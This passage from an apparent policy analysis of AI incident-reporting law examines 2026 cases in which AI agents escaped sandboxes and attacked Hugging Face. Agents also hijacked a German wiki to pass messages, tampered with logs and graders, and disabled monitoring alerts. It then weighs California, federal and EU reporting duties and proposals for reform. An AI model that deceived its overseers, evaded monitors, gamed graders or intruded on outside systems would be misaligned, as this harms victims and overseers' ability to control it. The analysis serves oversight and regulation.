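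About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. In a post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) says agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI's summary, most of the agents already had the correct answers but had read online that the test also checked how an agent found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

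The investigators examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. Wijk and his colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

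Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days, but it cannot establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. A regulator would need to know that to decide whether the company reported on time.

### The German wiki and the other breakouts

Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts in two months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW cites Reuters reporting that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI also said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events.

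OpenAI disclosed another escape on 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face incident. A pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI had paused the model.

Anthropic and Meta have since publicised incidents of their own. Mission Local reports that their models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of outside organisations, but doesn't name them. Four nonprofits alleged further incidents when they sued five developers in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that Claude got round a paywall to reach vote counts held by the state of Georgia. They also allege that OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health database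 and tried to hack a University of New Mexico digital library. The complaint cites press reports for each allegation.

The same complaint refers to reports that developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of attacks and similar events. Such a total would be hard to interpret because the examples differ so much. Entering a health database is an intrusion under almost any cyber law. But sending the police a false tip need not involve access to anyone's system, so it may not be a cyber incident, even though it could lead detectives to investigate an innocent person.

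### Testing the attack against California's law

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident could apply, the provision on models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide that provision into three elements and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They wrote in July, before OpenAI and the METR team published findings that strengthen the case for reporting.

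**Deception.** To meet this criterion, the agents must have used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report has since confirmed that some did. Agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and put malicious code into the program that judged their answers. Their written reasoning was "highly explicit" about the deception.

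In mitigation, OpenAI says that none of the attempts to alter records that it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that there was little evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers as opposed to automated graders. The failure of the attempts should not matter much, because SB 53 covers a model's use of deceptive techniques whether or not they succeed. The target matters more, because although a grader belongs to the developer, it scores answers, and OpenAI could argue that it is not part of the "controls or monitoring" the law protects.

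A later discovery fits SB 53's wording better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether SB 53 covered this depends on whether the agents used deception to do it.

**The exception for evaluations.** The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED was therefore wrong to report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, as was Mission Local, which described the law in similar terms. Arnold and Llerena conclude that ExploitGym was not designed to elicit deceptive techniques, let alone an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably met. The exception is even less relevant to the events of May, many of which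 happened while OpenAI was training its models rather than evaluating them.

An Anthropic test that KQED describes shows what the exception is more likely to cover. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. If the model had deceived Anthropic to get out, the company could say it had asked for something close to that. It would have more trouble explaining why the model then found a way onto the wider internet.

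**Catastrophic risk.** The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk to some degree.

However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. OpenAI could reply that the agents were running without the safeguards its customers' models have. In its later experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That reply is reasonable for products on sale, but less convincing for a law that also covers internal use, because developers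 often deliberately remove those safeguards for internal use.

All three elements are arguable, and OpenAI had no duty to report if any one of them was missing. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, which reported the remark, does not say which element he thought was missing. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its findings on tampering, so he may not have known about the tampering. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cyber incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

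The law makes deception a condition of the first report, but it took weeks of investigation to establish whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. If SB 53 had applied from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the technical report came out. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, because the point of a report is to produce it.

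### What a federal rule might have changed

No general federal law clearly required OpenAI to report, because CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA was not in force and the company's shares were not listed. Had the proposed rule been in force, it might have required a report before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found signs that someone had administrator control of an internal service. Under the proposal, even brief access to privileged credentials could be reportable, and the agents had held such credentials since 26 June. A 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

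OpenAI's technical report describes the administrator account that its agents created as "unauthorized", which makes it hard for the company to argue that the agents were acting with its authority. The takeover of the research cluster on 19 July would be even easier to classify as reportable.

An early report probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand what the message board was for, so they could hardly have explained it to CISA. The report might have described a compromised package service that the company had already rebuilt. It would mainly have been useful later, as a record, not written for the public, of what OpenAI knew on 5 July.

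### OpenAI's reports to the EU

Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before release. He treats the attacking model as unreleased, which is true of the model that did most of the damage.

The argument that the exemption for testing before release applies is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 to customers, though the agents in the test ran it with fewer safeguards. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit and made a Hugging Face server execute its code. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. If GPT-5.6 was on the EU market at the time, the exemption does not fit those actions well. The Code of Practice would then have given OpenAI five days to report a serious cyberattack.

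OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack and also filed a report about the German wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the wiki report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. He also said that reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which obligation the wiki report was meant to meet. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether the agents ran a released model. The filing could have been compulsory, precautionary or voluntary. If it was compulsory, the missing filing date matters, because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks by early September.

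### Hugging Face's own duties

Hugging Face may also have had to report. On 16 July, it said the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. OpenAI's technical report later showed the agents had reached at least some users' data, including a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account.

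Whether the GDPR required a notification depends on what data the agents accessed. The private files that OpenAI describes were mostly material for hacking tests, which may contain little personal data. But the agents also got into the company's messaging platform, where they may have read staff names and conversations, which would count as personal data. The public accounts are not detailed enough to show whether anyone was at risk.

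NIS2 is a closer fit. Hugging Face is probably a cloud provider, because it lets users run their own applications on its computers. The theft of four private code repositories also looks like the exfiltration of trade secrets. In a country that had adopted the directive, Hugging Face would therefore have had to give a warning within 24 hours. If French or Irish law governs the company, it had no enforceable duty to do so yet.

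US state breach laws would have applied only if the agents acquired the kinds of personal information those laws list. Hugging Face's report to the FBI was probably voluntary, like its public announcement.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general used consumer protection law to ask questions that had not been asked under SB 53. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of any earlier intrusions by its models, and to stop the tests that had led to the attack. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

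The letter was not a subpoena, so it did not force OpenAI to hand anything over. It stated that it relied on public reporting, and it cited Reuters, the BBC and Hugging Face's technical timeline for most of its facts. Even its account of the warning signs came from journalists' sources.

On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and announced a subpoena for documents to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. According to Mission Local, members of Congress also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success.

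California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

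Without a definition of losing control, the figure of 80 could include anything from a model opening a forbidden web page to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI might also have found so many cases because it searched its records more thoroughly than its competitors did. Even if most of the cases were trivial, the state learned about them through an investigation rather than through the incident reporting system that SB 53 created.

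Bonta is not suing OpenAI for failing to file such a report. The first page of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and in the introduction he argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order to stop the practices.

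OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, citing its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, in which a model departs from its instructions or goals. It complained that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its statement, as Smalley quotes it, does not address the figure of 80. No court has ruled on the allegations.

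### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

There is a good argument that voluntary disclosure worked. OpenAI announced its role the day after it found the connection, sooner than SB 53 or the Code of Practice would have required. Its technical report contains far more than California's form requires, and other developers can read it, unlike a confidential filing. JFrog learned about the flaws in its software and could fix them for everyone. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. OpenAI had also disclosed the model that posted to GitHub, and no outsider was known to have complained before it did.

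But OpenAI could not keep quiet about the attack on Hugging Face, which had already announced it, told the FBI and found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI did not mention the sighting in May or the alerts of 27 June and 5 July in its first announcement or in the updates it added that month (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, and the next day OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). The full timeline appeared five weeks after the announcement, by which time 15 states had written to the company and one had issued a subpoena.

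OpenAI faced much less pressure to disclose the German wiki incident than the Hugging Face one, because no victim had raised the alarm. Its leaders knew what had happened but said nothing in public for weeks, until outside researchers had found the posts. OpenAI may have spent those weeks investigating, and two incidents cannot prove a pattern. But these two suggest that voluntary disclosure is least reliable when nobody outside the company knows about an incident, which is when a government most needs a report.

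Voluntary disclosure also depends on each company's willingness to speak when others may not. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had revealed no similar events, which did not mean they had none. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, and California sued it within three months. A developer that has not disclosed a similar escape could reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer.

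## What counts of reports and studies of detection show

Case reports leave out any incident that a developer keeps quiet. Counts of official reports would help if anyone could compare them with the total number of incidents, but nobody has that total for AI. Most available AI figures are counts of laws, not incidents. Cyber law has a longer record.

### Filings under the SEC's rule

Listed companies have had to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K since 18 December 2023. Debevoise counted 26 companies that disclosed incidents under this item by the end of 2024. Seventeen filed in the first five months and nine in the next seven, so the monthly rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

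The most likely cause of the fall is that companies changed which Form 8-K item they used. The fall began after Gerding (2024), then a senior SEC official, issued a statement in May 2024 discouraging voluntary announcements under Item 1.05. His statement had no legal force, but companies began putting those announcements under Item 8.01 instead. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) lists 41 companies that disclosed incidents on Form 8-K between April 2024 and early 2025, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Someone who looked only at Item 1.05 might have concluded that serious incidents were becoming rarer.

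The latest count is harder to interpret because its start date is uncertain. According to ComplianceHub.wiki (2026), Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 on 21 May 2026, with five companies in both groups. The site describes these as totals since December 2023. That would mean only three companies joined the Item 1.05 list in almost 17 months, after 26 in the first year. The tracker seems more likely to start with Gerding's statement, which came out exactly two years before this count. The 29 would then be nine companies from the rest of 2024 and 20 since, at about the same monthly rate, and the total since the rule began would be about 46.

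Either way, only a few dozen of the thousands of companies under the rule have filed. This is partly deliberate, because the materiality test excludes incidents that investors would not care about. According to ComplianceHub.wiki, companies later found few of the incidents they had first disclosed voluntarily to be material. The rest may have been minor, or the companies may have been reluctant to call them serious. As of May 2026, according to the same site, the SEC had not brought an enforcement action over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, so there is little outside evidence on how well companies judge materiality.

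The totals are even less informative about frontier AI, because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic went public only after the May 2026 count. A theft of weights from either company would not have appeared in the totals, even if every covered company had complied fully.

### European notifications and voluntary reports

NIS2 requires each EU country to send ENISA a quarterly summary of the notifications its authorities have received. The summaries contain anonymised totals for significant incidents and for any lesser incidents and near misses that organisations chose to report. In these totals, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one incident, just like a serious outage at a web host.

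NIS2 totals also miss countries that have not yet adopted the directive, including Ireland. Part of any rise in the European total over the next year or two may come from these countries starting to collect reports.

Estimating how many victims report voluntarily is even harder, because the estimate has to include those who didn't report. The FBI could make such an estimate for the ransomware group Hive because it had secretly spent seven months inside the group's systems, where it could see whom Hive had attacked. In January 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

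This figure covers a single criminal group, so it may not hold for other attacks. But ransomware victims know about the attack, because the attacker demands money. A developer may not know that an intruder has copied its weights, and if it does know, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. There is no obvious reason to expect developers to report stolen weights voluntarily at a higher rate.

### Reports under the AI laws

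California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of reports under SB 53 until January 2027. Mission Local reports that at the August hearing where Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying, she also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If she was right, an early count of zero reports would not have been suspicious.

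The incidents of summer 2026 make a low count of reports harder to interpret. State officials had concluded that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Mission Local writes that it also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the hijacked German wiki. If that disputed reading is right, California could have received no reports about the year's best-known model failures even if every developer obeyed the law.

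The annual summary may not show whether developers comply. According to CalMatters, it will cover incidents reported by the public as well as by developers. Unless the Office separates the two groups, readers won't be able to tell which incidents developers reported themselves. Because the summary will be anonymised, outsiders also won't be able to match it against incidents they already know about, which would be the simplest way to find missing reports.

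At least two reports to authorities in the EU are publicly known. OpenAI made both, one about Hugging Face and one about the German wiki. The total could be higher, because other developers may have reported confidentially.

Before California's reporting duty began, Rishi Bommasani, a member of a Stanford University group that tracks transparency in AI, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies the group had recently studied regularly carried out incident reports. If the summary shows that more than three developers reported incidents, the law may have changed their behaviour, though there were also more incidents to report in 2026.

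### Counting the rules themselves

Schwab and colleagues counted the rules that could produce reports, searching the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026. Of their 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are operative provisions and 78 confirm that a provision is absent.

To be included, a document had to define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or address risks specific to it. A provision counted if it created or recommended a duty to notify someone of harm that the OECD would call serious. The researchers normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, so the 78 absences are records rather than countries. The researchers confirmed an absence only after searching every type of official source with a fixed set of terms and asking an outside expert to check the results for that jurisdiction. Ten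 of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in two of them, France and Germany.

The 27 "operative" provisions are weaker than that word suggests. Some are recommendations, some are in bills that have not passed, and six only promise or authorise a reporting system that does not yet exist. Six of the 27 set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU provisions, and the third covers the Brazilian judiciary's own use of generative AI.

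Nine of the provisions apply to AI providers, but only three are binding and in force, all in EU law. However, a government can leave out penalties on purpose. India's planned national database of AI incidents separates reporting from punishment so that companies will be more willing to come forward. It may be fair to count such a provision as incomplete when testing enforceability, but that doesn't show that companies will report less.

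The survey leaves out the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models. It also excludes general cyber laws that don't address general-purpose AI, so it would not normally count NIS2, even though that law's rule on trade secrets fits stolen weights well. The survey therefore probably understates how many jurisdictions could require a report of a theft. But Schwab and colleagues warn that a reporting channel borrowed from another field keeps its original trigger for reporting, such as a personal data breach or an outage, which the stolen-weights case would not meet.

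*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 index from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, grades 24 countries, including the United States and China, from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators. It uses evidence up to 31 August 2026. More governments watch for AI risks in general than have a working system for companies to report specific incidents. About two-thirds of the countries reached S or A on monitoring AI risks, while about a quarter did so on incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

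To get an A on reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling a specific incident. Because of the last condition, the index is one of the few sources with any evidence of what happens in practice, although one published case is enough to meet it. The top grade, S, is for "near-miss sharing". To get it, a country must also have formal arrangements for sharing reports, but it doesn't have to cover near misses if it has responded officially to an incident in a public database.

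The index and the survey also treat the same laws differently. The index counts the EU's AI Act for France and Germany, while Schwab and colleagues record that neither country has a reporting duty of its own. The index excludes general cybersecurity rules, as the survey largely does. The index's researchers marked an arrangement absent if they found no evidence of it in the sources they listed, but warned that it might still exist. The World Internet Conference publishes no overall scores or rankings, so the index can't show which country's reporting system works best.

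### Reporting depends on detection

An incident has to be noticed before anyone can report it. If nobody detects a theft, neither India's six-hour deadline nor California's 15-day one would ever begin, so shortening them wouldn't help. Companies that do detect an incident can take weeks to do so, as OpenAI did with its agents, or more than a year, as Google did with its engineer.

A 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of how companies notice problems in AI services. It covered production incidents (failures in services already in use) at generative AI cloud services. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. Sidhu and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic gaps in automated monitoring.

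The monitors may have caught fewer than 61.7% of all incidents, because the study could include only those that somebody eventually found. Any incidents that both people and monitors missed would lower the share.

The 38.3% figure can't be applied directly to stolen weights or escaped models. When a cloud service fails, customers' complaints can alert the provider to a problem its monitoring missed. But nobody outside the company experiences a failure when a thief copies weights. If the developer's security tools and staff miss the theft, it may stay hidden until the thief uses or publishes the model in a way that others recognise.

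Much of AI companies' monitoring is aimed at misuse by customers rather than theft of model weights. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that check prompts and answers as the model runs, slower checks on exchanges that the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These can help a developer notice a customer using its model to hack a hospital. They would not necessarily reveal an intruder copying the weights from a storage server, since the intruder does not have to send the model a prompt.

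A frontier model's weights make a very large file, so copying them quickly creates unusual network traffic, which can help developers detect theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives its security tools more chance to notice and block a transfer. The company's description does not show how often this defence would catch a thief. A thief could copy the file slowly, and an insider might be able to move it by a route that the company normally permits.

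More monitoring also produces more alerts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms, and that a more sensitive monitor adds to this work. A company may therefore record an early sign of an incident without anyone recognizing it, and a regulator will not hear about the incident until someone does.

The evidence may also be spread across several organisations. A cloud provider could see the traffic, the developer could see the login, and a company that the model attacked could see the damage. Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so detection has to draw on partners, users and outside researchers. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that requires anyone to combine reports from different AI providers. An authority could therefore receive several reports about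 the same underlying failure and treat them as unrelated.

### What a low number of reports can mean

Based on the available evidence, a low number of reported model failures is unlikely to mean that few happened. Schwab and colleagues note that in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The sample is small, and tests that push models to their limits probably produce more of these events than ordinary use does. Still, the institute found many cases when it looked, and OpenAI has reportedly admitted to California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

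Public databases are a weaker check. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its definition of an incident is much broader than a theft of weights or an escape from a test, so most of these cases may not be the kind that frontier AI laws cover. Changes in press attention can also affect such databases. The World Internet Conference notes that because the OECD's monitor collects media reports, growth in its records does not necessarily mean equal growth in incidents.

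High reporting thresholds better explain a low count in California, where the count would exclude any theft of weights that hurt nobody and, under the state's interpretation, the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases, a low count mostly reflects the legal definition and is very weak evidence of how safe the developers are.

Non-compliance is possible too, but difficult to prove from a count. Proving it requires evidence that an incident met the threshold, that the company knew about it, and that the company did not report it. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and audits can produce such evidence. When the threshold is as uncertain as the one in California's provision on deception, a company may also fail to report because it honestly reads the law differently from the regulator.

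When few incidents are reported, poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out, and it matters most for stolen weights. The reports that do arrive can offer some evidence of how well companies detect intrusions. If they often describe intrusions that began months before the company noticed, there are probably others that companies have not yet found. If companies usually learn of intrusions from outsiders, their own monitoring is probably weak. But if no developer reports a theft, an authority has no detection times to examine and can't tell whether the developers' defences held or their monitoring failed.

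## Design studies: what AI-specific reporting should add

California's AI law requires a frontier developer in the state to report a theft of its weights only if the theft has already led to death or injury, and better detection would not change that requirement. Several researchers have designed reporting duties specifically for AI. They disagree mostly about how early a company should have to report and to whom.

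Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones from professionals and the public. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, starts from "adverse event" reporting, through which drug makers tell regulators about harmful side effects. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) covers only the most extreme dangers. Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the attack on Hugging Face, want to fix the state AI laws. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine industries without settling on one design. Sidhu and colleagues provide a reporting form.

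| Proposal | Trigger | Who reports | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Model theft or loss of control, even without harm, and other events that reveal new risks | Frontier developers, including for unreleased models | A simple notice where speed matters, details later | State agencies, which share with federal and allied bodies |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case | Providers of publicly deployed frontier systems | What happened, its effects and the response, within 24 hours | A government agency that can investigate and order changes |
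| Dixon and Frase | Incidents that regulations would define | Companies by law, others by choice | A standard core, with additions for each field | An independent outside body, plus an investigation agency |
| Gailmard and colleagues | At first, a short list of severe events | Core AI developers by law, others by choice | Consistent data that agencies can act on | Existing agencies where possible |
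| Wei and Heim | Clear thresholds, with a channel for near misses | Companies, staff, users and the public | For severe incidents, an early report and later amendments | A regulator for accountability, another body for learning |
| Sidhu and colleagues | None specified | Developers, deployers, users and third parties | Linked initial, follow-up and final reports | An outside body |

### Reporting before anyone gets hurt

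Arnold and Llerena propose the simplest change, requiring developers to report model theft or loss of control even if nobody was harmed. They point out that a law limited to deaths and massive damage mostly yields information the government would have anyway. Deception by a model would still trigger a report, but a developer could no longer stay silent on the grounds that deception was hard to prove. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of events likely to change officials' view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced hacking ability. This would cover surprises that legislators had not listed, but a developer could claim that it had expected the behaviour.

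Other dangerous industries already report events that hurt nobody. Ortega gives the example of a nuclear operator that notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 because one plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in if the reactor core melts, had not worked for eight hours. The operator had to report this even though nothing suggested that the core would melt. A rule in biology is a closer parallel to a model leaving its test environment. The National Institutes of Health requires a report within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment in a genetic engineering laboratory, even if the organism was never close to making anyone ill.

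Staff can apply these rules without predicting harm. An engineer can tell whether the containment was working, and a biologist can tell whether something spilled. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's test for serious hazards, which requires judging whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. If a developer learned that someone was about to use its model against a water treatment plant, its staff might not be able to tell how dangerous the attack would be, especially with no water engineer on call.

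Near misses also make up most of the evidence in some fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a law that counts only serious harm would exclude most of the incidents a government could learn from.

Ortega's own trigger is more elaborate and depends on a "national security case", a structured argument that a frontier system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would write this case before releasing the system, breaking the argument into smaller claims and supporting each with evidence. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws, and cite an experiment in which novices with the model did no better than novices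 without it. After release, the developer would have to report any event that weakened a claim. If it had claimed that its model could not help such a person attack critical infrastructure, and then found a customer using it against an electricity substation, it would have 24 hours to tell the government.

This regime would probably cover the AI-run intrusion case, because a successful attack on a hospital is evidence against a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Weight theft could qualify if the developer's argument relied on filters or monitoring that a thief need not use. The model-failure case would not be covered, because Ortega limits the regime to publicly deployed systems, though he notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use.

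Ortega admits that the trigger also rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims reintroduce the vagueness he wants to avoid, since the developer must then decide whether one incident makes a risk "unacceptable". He does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

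The usual objection to an early trigger is that it produces too many reports. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports. They advise starting with a few severe events and expanding later, as the Food and Drug Administration did with Sentinel, its drug safety system. By contrast, according to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase argued in a 2025 follow-up for mandatory reporting of all incidents, however minor, and of near misses.

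A law can limit reporting to a few kinds of events without requiring that someone be injured. Gailmard and colleagues include security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior" among their examples of severe events, so their advice is compatible with reporting stolen weights immediately. There are also few frontier developers, so an agency could read a short notice about every loss of control, even if each developer had as many as OpenAI reportedly admitted to California. Reports on every harmful prompt that a chatbot refused would be too numerous to read.

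Small gaps in a definition also matter. Wei and Heim cite a study of state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A rule on stolen weights should therefore cover encrypted copies whenever the thief may have the key.

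### Who should report, and to whom

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or help a regulator hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong.

American aviation separates mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while pilots and other staff can describe mistakes to a voluntary system run by the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from these voluntary reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The voluntary system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

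NASA also runs a version of this system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and rarely share technical details. Their study focuses on accidents and leaves out security incidents such as stolen weights. A developer's report of a break-in might help an adversary, a risk that doesn't arise when a pilot admits a mistake.

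*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated to cost $10–25 million a year. Companies that contributed could get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports. That access might persuade a developer to share a strange test result, but it seems a weak incentive to admit the theft of its best model. A voluntary system is therefore more useful as an addition to a legal duty to report than as a replacement for one.

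A legal duty to report raises the problem of liability. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which makes later investigations harder. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor" from punitive enforcement for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct.

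Complete immunity would go too far. Research on breach laws also found that compulsory reports to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some of that benefit may depend on companies expecting consequences. CIRCIA is a reasonable compromise because it protects the report but lets authorities act on evidence they obtain elsewhere.

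More than one organisation should be able to report. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Evidence of AI incidents is spread even more widely, across victims, developers and cloud companies. Dixon and Frase would let members of the public report too, which could help when a model interferes with a website whose owner has no security team.

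Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit in a state office with little authority. They want states to share national security information with the federal government, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of internal use. They note that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, an American agency could learn about an American model from European authorities.

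Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, as transport safety boards do. Ortega proposes an agency that could also order developers to change their safety procedures. Nuclear regulators have such powers, but can be slow to use them. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI, so an investigator would need to issue warnings well before it finished investigating.

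### What a report should contain

California's form requires little more than a date and a short statement. Sidhu and colleagues propose a much more detailed template. The receiving body gives each incident a number, which links the first report to later ones. The reporter marks dates and damage figures as known, estimated or unknown, so a company can file early, while some details are still uncertain.

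The template works better for reporting a faulty system than for reporting stolen model weights. Its list of harms includes physical, financial, environmental and reputational harm, but not the copying of weights. It covers what the system "did or failed to do", but in a theft the model may have done nothing. Under the template, an incident ends when the system returns to normal, but in the stolen-weights case the system never stopped working. A form for weight theft would need to record which model the thief took, whether the copy was complete, whether the thief could decrypt it, and which safeguards no longer applied.

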